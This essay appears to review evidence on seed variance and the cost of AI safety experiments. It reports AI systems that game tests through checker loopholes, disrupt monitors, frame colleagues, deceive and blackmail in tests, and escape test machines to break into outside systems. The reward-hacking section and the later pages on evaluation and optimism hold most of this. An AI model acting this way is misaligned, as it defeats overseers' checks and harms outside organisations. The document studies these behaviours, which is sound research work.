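Under the reward for correct decisions, the effect is positive in two runs and negative in the third. Each of the three effects is statistically significant if every conversation counts as a separate piece of evidence, so a researcher with only one run could have published either conclusion with apparent confidence. The bonus looks better on average by 0.056, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.054. Mendi and Bent conclude that comparisons between rewards should treat the training run as the unit of evidence.

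In most of these experiments, the results that varied less between seeds were close to what the training aimed at, such as solving programming problems or reasoning in Greek. Training constrained gender bias and answer format less, so they could vary more. A model's learned goal could also vary between seeds if several goals would earn the same reward in training.

### Runs that fall into two groups

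Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some runs had learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and others failed, with few in between. An average and a standard deviation describe such results poorly.

They looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. Pretraining it repeatedly would have cost too much, so 80 times they gave the last part of the network new random weights and trained the whole model further. The training text mixed news articles with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most runs never learned to give a valid answer. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other scoring at least 25%,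 the rate for guessing. Above 20%, every run learned the format. A model three times as large learned it in every run at 10%, but its runs split in the same way when the questions made up less of the text.

Zhao and colleagues use this to explain why abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The chance of learning the ability may rise smoothly with size, but anyone who trains only one model at each size sees failures and then a success. The split persisted when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error.

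A few runs can easily miss one of the groups. If a third of runs end up in the bad group, three runs will all be good about 30% of the time, and their close agreement will look like stability. However, these experiments concern abilities that a model can only just learn, and Zhao and colleagues did not test whether harmful behaviour splits the same way.

### Reward hacking outside Anthropic

AISI's work bears more directly on safety. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that cheating can lead to broader misalignment, but outsiders had neither the model nor the tasks they used. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment with open models, using Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion weights and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion.

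The models had to solve difficult programming problems, and the software that checked their solutions had three loopholes. One allowed a program to stop before the tests ran and still report success. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described the loopholes. They then trained briefly on instructions before going through reinforcement learning, where the prompt did not mention the loopholes.

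In the version with documents, Golechha and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning twice for each model, with different seeds. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in both runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows the share of the Olmo models' responses that an AI judge rated as misaligned.

| Test | 7B, seed 1 | 7B, seed 2 | 32B, seed 1 | 32B, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
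| Questions about alignment | 5.5% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Disrupting a monitor | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% |
| Framing a colleague | 65% | 39% | 25% | 15% |
| Overall score | 12.8% | 10.0% | 6.3% | 5.7% |

The two 7B runs differ by 26 points in how often the model framed a colleague, but by less than 3 points overall. One reason is that the model interfered less with the monitor in the run with more framing, which was also true of the 32B runs. Another is that the overall score matches the sum of the four rates divided by six, not four. Anthropic's original set had six tests, but Golechha and colleagues dropped two as unsuitable for open models. Dividing by four gives 19.3% and 15.0% for the 7B runs.

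Random variation in the models' answers probably cannot explain the 26-point gap. The framing rates are all whole percentages, which is consistent with 100 attempts per model. With that many attempts, the standard error of the gap would be about 7 points. The 10-point gap between the 32B runs is less than two standard errors and might disappear with more testing.

Either 7B run would have alerted a developer to a serious problem, but a single run would have been much less useful for judging whether a fix worked. If a developer had changed the training and used a new seed, the framing rate might have fallen from 65% to 39%. The new training would have seemed to remove two-fifths of the problem, even though changing the seed alone can produce that drop.

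Neither seed is inherently worse. Because of a configuration mistake, Golechha and colleagues also trained models with both the documents and the prompt about loopholes. In that version, the first 7B seed framed a colleague 44% of the time and the second 71%.

Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models in the same way but with the loopholes closed. Both Olmo models framed colleagues significantly more often than their comparison models did. The rise in the 7B model's overall score was less certain, because its comparison model had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. The largest GPT-OSS model showed little increase when it learned to cheat from the prompt, and its overall score fell in the version with both documents and prompt. They describe the cheating as consistent and the broader misalignment as inconsistent.

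In a later study, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found even less misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and the largest GPT-OSS model on a wide variety of coding tasks with loopholes, and left the models to discover the loopholes. Both learned to cheat and went on to cheat on some unfamiliar tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. But their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with the monitor, as it had before training.

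Yudelson and Ivanov even tried to provoke broader misalignment. Partway through training, they added a prompt that described cheating as a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model. They hoped that cheating despite the prompt would teach the model to see itself as bad. Cheating dipped briefly and then recovered, and results on the misalignment tests hardly changed.

Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that they may have tried too few seeds. If half of all such runs led to broad misalignment, two runs would both show none a quarter of the time. But the studies also differ in ways that could matter more. Yudelson and Ivanov used no documents about cheating, and they suggest that such documents may teach a model to treat cheating as one trait of a malicious character. Their tasks called for many different tricks, so the models may have learned a collection of techniques without any general disposition.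 Their model with the most obvious cheating, GPT-OSS, is also one in which AISI saw little misalignment. Neither of Yudelson and Ivanov's models is immune to broad misalignment, though, because both developed it after fine-tuning on bad examples.

Separating these explanations would take runs with and without the documents on the same model and tasks, with several seeds of each.

### Does the early path decide the outcome?

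Hubinger's talk and the essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* contrast two ways that training might work. With high path dependence, small early differences between runs lead to different final models. What a model learns first affects what it learns next, and an early solution can remove the pressure to find another. With low path dependence, runs take different routes to similar final models, because the data and the algorithm's general tendencies determine the result.

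Hubinger finds evidence for both high and low path dependence. The BERT experiments suggest the former, as do cases in reinforcement learning where the same set-up sometimes succeeds and sometimes learns almost nothing. As evidence for the latter, he describes models that seem for a long time to learn nothing general about an arithmetic task and then arrive at exactly the right method. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence when he gave the talk. The newer studies suggest that it varies with the model and the behaviour. In Zhao's experiments, the same mixture of text produced different results across runs of a small model but consistent results across runs of a larger one.

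One safe run is much more useful if path dependence is low, because another run of the same method would probably be safe too, even at a different company with slightly different code. A bad result would also repeat, so a developer whose model turned out deceptive could not expect a new seed to fix it and would have to change the method.

If path dependence is high, one training run that produces a safe model is weak evidence that the next will too. The essay also describes ways that high path dependence could help. Early interventions could have lasting effects, and a check midway through training might reliably predict what the finished model will be like, which would be useful if the finished model were too capable to inspect. A developer could also train several models and keep the one that tested best, though this might favour a model that was merely good at passing tests.

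The essay leaves open whether consistency between runs trades off with consistency over time. PolyPythias offers a little evidence on whether final performance can be predicted mid-training. In the two outlier runs, statistics of the weights became unusual long before scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues could predict final performance reliably only after 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much money by stopping a bad run.

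### How many safe runs are enough?

Suppose each run of a training method has the same unknown probability *p* of producing an unsafe model, and a developer trains *k* models that all prove safe. The rule of three is too rough for only a few runs, but the exact formula behind it gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

The table uses the earlier prices of $250 million for a full run and $30 million for repeating only post-training.

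| Safe runs | Upper bound on the chance of an unsafe run | Full runs | Post-training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $250 million | $30 million |
| 3 | 63% | $750 million | $90 million |
| 10 | 26% | $2.5 billion | $300 million |
| 59 | 5% | $14.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 299 | 1% | $75 billion | $9 billion |

The cheaper runs share one pretrained model, so their bound covers only the chance that post-training goes wrong from that starting point.

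The bounds also assume that testers recognise every unsafe model. If testers miss half of them, the bound doubles, so after ten models pass, the upper bound on the risk is 52%. Better testing can lower this towards 26%, but going below that requires more training runs. If an unsafe model always passes, as a sufficiently capable deceptive one might, passing the tests gives no evidence of safety, however many models are tested.

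Developers usually know more than the formula assumes, and that knowledge can justify fewer runs. For example, a developer might think there is a 60% chance that the method always produces safe models, a 20% chance that it always produces unsafe ones, and a 20% chance that it produces each half the time. The chance that the first run produces an unsafe model is then 30%. A safe result rules out the always-unsafe case and makes the mixed case less likely, so the chance for the next run falls to about 7%. After three safe runs, it is 2%.

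Under the formula that assumes no prior knowledge, the figure could still be as high as 63% after the same three runs. Nearly all of the difference comes from the developer's initial belief that seeds probably don't matter, so the developer needs evidence for it. Seed experiments on similar models and behaviour could provide some.

Measuring how often each model misbehaves also gives more information than labelling it safe or unsafe. If results follow a bell curve and three runs have average *m* and standard deviation *s*, the next run will fall within about 5*s* of *m*, with 95% confidence. That range is 59 to 64% for the success rate under the programming study's loose reward, but 52 to 96 for the score in the Greek study, which is too wide to predict much. The calculation would also fail for runs that fall into two groups, since three runs from one group give no information about the other.

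There is little published evidence about the effect of seeds near frontier scale. The largest repeated pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues listed in 2025 were by Madaan and colleagues, who trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, each run took about 9 × 10²¹ operations. Each would cost about $22,000 at the prices assumed for the $250 million run, which needs about 11,000 times as much computation. A company that had repeated a full frontier run might well keep the results private, so the lack of larger runs on that list is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

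## Can cheaper experiments stand in for a frontier rerun?

Hardly anyone can spend $250 million to learn what one part of training does, so researchers look for substitutes. They train much smaller models, repeat only the end of a run, or estimate without retraining what removing some data would do. Recently, they have also begun delegating experiments to AI agents. Most of these substitutes cost a tiny fraction of what a full rerun would, but like the animal studies that precede drug trials, they are useful only if they predict the results of the full version.

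### Training on stories about well-behaved AIs

Pretraining data contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive people or escape their control. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) investigated whether training on this writing makes a model behave worse.

They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and about 550 billion tokens of training before post-training. One was trained on ordinary text and another on text with most mentions of AI filtered out. For the other two, the researchers added invented articles, papers and stories, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision and chose well or badly. They then described situations to each model and had it pick one of two actions. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action.

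| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues generated roughly 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each question in the first column, so a model might just have learned the answers. They generated none for the questions in the second column. On those questions, the good documents worked almost as well as on the first set, but the bad ones made no difference.

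The benefit remained after post-training on demonstrations and preferences. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Each full run took about 20,000 H100 hours. At the $2.25 an hour assumed earlier, that is $45,000, or about 1/5,500 of the cost of the $250 million run.

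OpenAI then tried the same documents on a far more capable model, similar to o4-mini and trained to reason before it answers. OpenAI trained one copy of a pretrained model on about 340 million tokens of good documents, trained another on the same amount of bad ones, and left a third alone. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure the documents' effect.

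On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together than in the original study. But on most of the seven chat tests, the model trained on good documents and the model trained on bad ones scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the model trained on bad documents did best. OpenAI also ran agent tests, including impossible coding tasks that test whether a model will cheat, and found no significant difference between the three models' average scores.

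### Why the effect faded

Other large models have responded to documents like these, so the larger model's size may not be the explanation. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a task in which a model chooses ships for trading runs, either by following a charter of rules or by seeking profit. They midtrained models on up to a billion tokens about one motive or the other, then fine-tuned them on examples where both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, a model with 110 billion weights that had been trained on documents favouring the charter followed it 90% of the time. A copy trained on documents about profit chose profit 92% of the time.

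The same documents had no effect on a model with 4 billion weights at any amount tried. A researcher who could afford only that model would have dismissed a method that works on larger ones, at least in this simple setting. Young also reports that midtraining on documents taught Nemotron 120B to misbehave only in a special mode marked by a new token. Size alone therefore seems unlikely to explain OpenAI's result.

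Later training is a better candidate. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured profit. The share of choices that followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%, even though the model had trained on 190 million tokens about the charter. In a separate experiment, they compared demonstrations with reinforcement learning as the last stage of training. After demonstrations, the model midtrained on the charter had a rate of following it 34 percentage points higher than a comparison model's. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points.

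These models could still recite the charter and said they preferred following rules to making money. Some models that reasoned in writing quoted the charter and then chose profit. OpenAI's reasoning training could have had a similar effect, by rewarding correct answers until the documents had little influence on what the model did.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning in Claude models, but their reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI's was not. Perhaps what a model learns in midtraining lasts only when later training encourages the same behavior.

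OpenAI suggests that documents might have a more lasting effect if developers added them earlier. The results of Tice and colleagues mostly count against this. After post-training, a model that had received the good documents only in the final 1% of its earlier training chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had received them throughout. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding moral reflections to 10% of documents from the start of pretraining cut successful attacks on a small model by 63%. But that model then had only supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show whether the effect of early documents survives reasoning training.

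The amount of data could also matter. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues used about 500 million in their late-stage experiments. But Baines and colleagues found that large changes in the number of midtraining tokens affected behaviour less than small changes in the fine-tuning examples. The choice of documents may matter more than the number. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used documents that discussed the specification the model was meant to follow, and training on them substantially reduced misbehaviour in agent tests.

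Both teams trained only one model for each condition. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 45% to 9%, particularly since Tice and colleagues saw large drops whether they added the documents throughout training, in midtraining or at the end. OpenAI's smaller and less consistent differences are harder to interpret. Chance might explain why bad documents sometimes seemed to help, and could hide a modest benefit from good ones.

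The two teams also measured different things. A 6.9-billion-weight model of this kind can choose between two written actions but cannot work as an agent, so Tice and colleagues could not run OpenAI's agent tests. The small experiment predicted the right order on the questions both teams used, but it could not predict whether a model that chose the right answers in a questionnaire would also behave better when it had tools and a task to finish. Pretraining the same small model with fifty different seeds would not have helped with this.

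The $300 million midtraining experiment priced earlier could distinguish between most of these explanations if researchers tested its six models as agents before and after reasoning training. Running it on smaller models that can still act as agents would cost much less.

### Can small models pick the right data?

AI companies already rely on small experiments to choose their pretraining data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by training 1,050 models, using 25 collections of text, 14 model sizes up to a billion weights, and three random seeds. For every pair of collections, it checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large one.

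Tests on models with 150 million weights identified the right collection in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores at both sizes follow bell curves, that implies a correlation of about 0.81 between them. This is a good test by the standards of Scannell and Bosley, whose drug-screening examples showed how much harm a low correlation does. A small run used about 2% as much computing as a large one, so by the earlier formula it cost roughly $30 instead of $1,500. At the same ratio, a developer planning a $250 million run would spend $5 million on each small one.

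Accuracy varied a lot from test to test. On an easy science quiz, models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the large models' computing gave useful predictions. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the only predictions better than chance came from partly trained versions of the large models themselves. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating a trend from several small sizes, but none predicted better for the computing it used than ranking the collections at one size. Random seeds added some noise too, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points among large models trained on the same collection.

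*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compared small and large models by their prediction error instead of by how often they answered correctly. Across ten sets of training data, the errors of small models correlated closely with those of a model that used 175 times as much computing. At 370 times, the correlation weakened on two of six tests. Small models could be informative even when their answers were no better than guesses, because training data still changed the probability they assigned to the right answer. Safety researchers might likewise measure the probability that a small model assigns to a deceptive reply, long before it deceives anyone. This would be harder for misbehaviour that takes an agent many steps.

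These predictions can depend on details that have nothing to do with the data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, could reverse the ranking of two datasets. They explain why by approximating how one step of size η changes the error on test text:

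change ≈ −η*a* + η²*b*/2

Here *a* measures how well the direction of the step suits the test text, and *b* reflects the curvature of the error. Suppose one dataset has *a* = 1 and *b* = 20, and another has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first dataset reduces the error by 0.009 and the second by 0.0085. At 0.03, the reductions are 0.021 and 0.0225, so the second dataset now looks better.

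When the learning rate is tiny, the η² term hardly matters and the ranking depends on *a*. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their small models with a much lower learning rate than usual. Across 23 datasets, the ranking from models with 125 million weights then correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned models with a billion weights.

A small experiment can also correctly predict that a method will work at scale even when researchers are wrong about why it works. Researchers had found that language models learn faster if they first train briefly on artificial sequences such as nested brackets. They thought the brackets taught something like grammar. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit persisted in models with up to 7 billion weights and as many as 100 billion training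 tokens, about fifty times more text than earlier studies had used. But models that gained from the method did not consistently do better on grammar. The gains came only from sequences that improved a model's ability to retrieve words from far back in a text. A developer could have relied on the small studies to decide whether to use brackets, but not to design better sequences.

These small-model studies measured ability and prediction error, but not the goals the models learned. Even the largest DataDecide model used about 1/170,000 of the computing used in the $250 million run.

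### Starting from a checkpoint

Frontier developers can avoid the problem of size by resuming training from a checkpoint of the real model, at the lower prices calculated earlier. The results from Tice and colleagues are encouraging, since adding documents during the last billion tokens gave most of the benefit of adding them throughout training. A billion tokens of further training costs roughly $100 for a model of that size.

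Developers can add training data to a checkpoint much more easily than they can remove the effects of data already used. A model saved at the end of pretraining has already learned from every story about rebellious machines in its data. A developer can train it on better stories and see what changes, but this doesn't show how the model would have turned out without the original ones. Tice and colleagues had to filter the data from the beginning of pretraining to find that removing text about AI lowered the misaligned share from 45% to 31%. The effects of the pretraining seed are also fixed by the end of pretraining.

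Late changes are still more practical. OpenAI says it concentrated on midtraining because developers can test changes there more safely than in pretraining, and are therefore more likely to adopt them. If a midtraining experiment fails, the company loses days of computing, but a failed change to pretraining could spoil its next model.

Baines and colleagues used an even shorter route, which they call grafting. They midtrained a base model, recorded how much each weight changed, and added those changes to a public version of the same model that had already been trained to follow instructions. This let them skip repeating the post-training. But it assumes that the effects of midtraining and post-training can be added together, which might not be true of a model that goes through them in order.

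### Estimating the effect of removing data

Data attribution methods are meant to identify which training examples are responsible for a model's behaviour. Many of them estimate what would happen if a developer removed an example and retrained the model.

Let *c*ᵢ be how much training example *i* counts, with 1 as the normal value and 0 for an example that has been removed. Let *f*(*c*) be something researchers can measure about the finished model, such as its error on a test question. If the change to the data is small, then

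*f*(*c*) ≈ *f*(1) + Σ (∂*f*/∂*c*ᵢ)(*c*ᵢ − 1)

Each derivative ∂*f*/∂*c*ᵢ is the influence of one example, and removing that example changes the measurement by about minus its influence. The remaining difficulty is to calculate the derivatives without retraining. If training has found the weights with the lowest average error on *n* examples, then removing example *z* changes the error on test question *z*′ by about

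(1/*n*) ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) lists how the error on *z* responds to a small change in each of the model's weights. The Hessian, *H*, describes how those responses change as the weights move. *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)/*n* estimates how far the weights would shift if the model were trained without *z*, and multiplying that shift by ∇*L*(*z*′) estimates the change in error on the test question.

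A toy model has one weight, fitted to 100 numbers by minimising half the squared distance to each. The best weight is the average, say 50. If one of the numbers is 149, its gradient is 50 − 149 = −99 and *H* is 1, so the formula predicts that removing it will shift the weight by −99/100, to 49.01. The actual new weight, the average of the other 99 numbers, is 49.

The formula is much harder to apply to language models. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Training also usually stops before it reaches a minimum. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that common ways of making the formula usable also change what it estimates.

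Researchers check the estimates against real reruns. They remove many random subsets of the data, retrain a model on what is left each time, and measure the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the models' errors, where 1 is a perfect match. With 1% of the data removed, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) scored 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning a language model with 2 billion weights. Existing methods scored 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on the language model. MAGIC is more accurate because it traces the derivative backwards through every step of training, without assuming that training reached a minimum. Its accuracy drops when researchers remove a fifth of the data, since the first formula is reliable only for small changes.

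Each measurement with MAGIC costs three to five times as much as training the model. For the $250 million run, explaining a single answer would cost $750 million to $1.25 billion. If the developer suspected only one set of documents, removing them and retraining the model would be cheaper. If the developer suspected thousands of sets, MAGIC would be better value, because one calculation gives the influence of every training example. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the cost by estimating the influences on many answers from a small number of such calculations.

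Ilyas and Engstrom also keep the seed fixed when they retrain, so their method estimates how one particular model would have turned out with different data. To learn what the training method tends to do, they would have to retrain with multiple seeds and average the results.

The methods that need much less computing can miss the most important documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but found less than 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

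Part of the problem is how these methods measure error. When a model gives the correct token a probability *p*, the usual gradient includes a factor of 1 − *p*. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore contributes only a hundredth as much as it would without that factor, even if it states the fact. Yu and colleagues removed the factor, and results improved by up to 4.9 times in tests that retrained models without the selected documents.

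Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, which showed whether the models had learned it from those sentences. The examples that attribution methods ranked as influential were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or fact.

Finding the source of a learned goal could be harder still. If a model learned from thousands of stories that AIs resist being shut down, removing any one story would probably change nothing, although removing all of them might change a lot. The case with 50 documents per fact is a mild version of this problem. Small models don't easily solve it either. Khaddaj and colleagues found that estimates from an image classifier a thousand times smaller were nearly as good as those from the full-sized one, but both scores (0.19 and 0.21) are poor.

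### Letting AI run the experiments

A company that cannot make its experiments larger can still run many more of them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's AI agents, mentioned earlier, worked on ten specific faults in teams of five, one fault at a time. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained a small model and received a score. It then started again with notes on what everyone had tried.

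The agents made more than 150 attempts to reduce deception in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. Their best method closed 82% of the gap between the original model's scores and perfect scores. Proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20% on average, although the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing the results. The agents' method also reduced deception in a model 4.5 times as large.

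The search used five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each, or about $960 in total, and 150 half-hour training runs use 75 chip-hours. Even if the chips add a few hundred dollars, the total is less than the cost of ten hours of a human researcher's time at the $150 an hour the study paid.

With so many attempts, luck is bound to inflate the top score. If 150 methods were equally good and random error in their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would still appear about 8 points better than average. Chen and colleagues guarded against this with a benchmark that the agents never saw. They also found that agents that worked on only one benchmark did not produce a fix that also worked on others.

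Anthropic has also tried the approach on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap to perfect scores, compared with 72% for the released model. The best solution used only about 2,000 training examples. This partial rerun at full scale shows that some questions about post-training can now be studied without a small model.

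Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. OpenAI's midtraining effect had largely faded after that kind of training. A developer could avoid this risk by applying the fix last, but it would then have repaired one model without learning why the training produced the fault, and it might have to find another fix for the next model.

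The agents also had public benchmarks to aim at. Choosing what to investigate is harder to automate. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI models compared pairs of proposals for safety research. Claude Fable 5 had the best reported result, matching experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time. The researchers' own agreement was an estimated 77%, and chance is 50%. With 92 pairs, 60% is about two standard errors above chance.

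Models do better when someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data or defending a model against hostile prompts. A separate AI agent wrote the code, so the test measured the choice of experiments rather than programming skill. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100 chip. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it needs about 17 hours to reach a result that takes the expert 40.

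This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results, measured relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. If both trends continued for a year, models would reach a given score with a sixteenth of the computing, but their final scores would be only about 1.8 times as high. The tasks were also small and quick to check, and 40 chip-hours cost about $90.

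### Chasing a moving frontier

Better judgement reduces the number of experiments a developer needs, but not the size of each one. Research may therefore not catch up soon, even though the sixteenfold growth in experimental efficiency is well above the fivefold growth a year that Epoch AI estimates for frontier training compute. If an AI researcher narrowed a list of suspected ingredients as well as the interpretability tool in the earlier example did, the remaining runs would still cost $270 million.

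More efficient pretraining would make each run cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that it let a developer match last year's $250 million model for a third of the cost. Three runs with different seeds would then cost what one did before. But the developer would presumably use the same methods to train a more capable model, and if that run also cost $250 million or more, repeating it would be no cheaper than before. The new methods could also change how the model behaves, so some of the old experiments would need repeating.

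Cheaper training would still let small experiments study more. Tice and colleagues could not test agents because the models they could afford to pretrain several times were not capable enough. If the same $45,000 buys a competent agent in a few years, a university group could pretrain several and test whether stories about AI affect how they act. That would help with misbehaviour that today's frontier models already show. To study behaviour that first appears in the newest and largest models, researchers would have to either wait until a cheap model could reproduce it, or pay for full-scale experiments.

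## Does the costly stage in AI sit where safety knowledge is made?

Drug companies spend more than half of a drug's development budget on human trials before approval, and these trials supply most of what is known about the drug's safety when it goes on sale. Whether AI developers also spend the most on the stage where they learn the most about safety depends on which stage corresponds to a clinical trial. It could arguably be the evaluation of a finished model, the frontier training run, or deployment, when the model is released to users.

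| Stage treated as the trial | Who bears the risk | What people learn | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Usually nobody, but outsiders if the model gets out of the test | How one model behaves in test situations | Thousands to millions of dollars |
| Frontier training run | Mainly the developer, which may waste its money | What the training method produced once, at full scale | About $250 million in the earlier example |
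| Deployment | Users and bystanders | How one model behaves in real use | Little extra for the developer, but others may pay for the harm |

Schons, in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, lists evaluation beside toxicology and animal studies, though it can seem closer to clinical trials because it comes just before a decision about releasing a particular product. A toxicologist gives the real drug to a substitute for a patient, and an evaluator puts the real model in a substitute for a real situation, so both results depend on how well the substitute represents the real thing.

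AI evaluations don't give patients a drug, so testers can try things that no ethics committee would allow in a clinical trial. But the tests can still cause harm. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic accidentally left test machines connected to the internet, and models that should have been isolated broke into the systems of three organisations. OpenAI's models escaped from another test and compromised Hugging Face's systems.

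A training run resembles a phase 3 trial in its price and in how long the company waits for the result. But a trial has hundreds of patients, often with a control group, while a training run yields one model and usually nothing to compare it with. Schons regards training as a kind of manufacturing, though it is also an important test of whether the developer correctly predicted the full-scale result from small experiments. A developer who wrote down predictions about the model's behaviour before the run could check them afterwards at almost no cost.

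Deployment exposes a model to real conditions on a far larger scale than any drug trial. If three million conversations passed without a particular harm, the rule of three would put the rate of that harm below one in a million, provided the developer would have noticed it. But patients in a trial have consented to take part, and an independent board monitors their safety. Schons finds no standard equivalent of these boards in AI, and a model can be used to harm people who have never used it.

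If evaluation or deployment corresponds to the clinical trial, AI developers, unlike drug companies, spend most of their money before the stage that produces safety knowledge. If the training run corresponds to the trial, the two industries look more alike, except that the AI developer gets only one observation for its money.

### The case that AI is better placed

In the essay *AI is easy to control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their argument that researchers can run a great many experiments on an AI, in varied simulated environments, and reset its memory each time. They say this makes the results reproducible and keeps the AI from adapting to the experimenters as a human subject might. Pope and Belrose also argue that training works against secret plans,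 because it can repurpose the parts of the network that support such a plan to improve performance.

Byrnes objects that the argument about experiments assumes an AI whose weights stay fixed while it works. An AI that kept learning, as people do, would change even from reading the morning newspaper, so earlier tests of it would be open to question. Developers could still copy such an AI, but each copy would become slightly different as it was used. Byrnes accepts that today's language models do not learn in this way, and finds many of the essay's optimistic claims plausible for future systems trained like them.

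Pope and Belrose also stress that developers can read and alter every weight. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* replies that having the weights is far from understanding what goes on in them.

A more recent version of the optimistic view does not require such understanding. Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, compares alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When metal fatigue in an engine causes an accident, regulators require engine inspections. Engineers also test in advance and build in spare parts. Decker expects AI developers to deal with faults one at a time in the same way. This would mostly require knowledge of the model, which is cheap to acquire.

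They also need cheap repairs, and here AI has an advantage over drug development. A drug company that finds that its molecule damages the liver can lower the dose or add a warning but cannot change how the molecule acts, whereas AI developers can often correct a model's behaviour. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates in tests, and that Anthropic fixed most of this before release. Fairly simple additions to post-training then brought blackmail and similar behaviour in tests down to essentially zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

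Results like these have changed some researchers' minds. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default* that as developers have applied more reinforcement learning, models have mostly become better at doing what developers intend. He thinks today's methods will probably be enough. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

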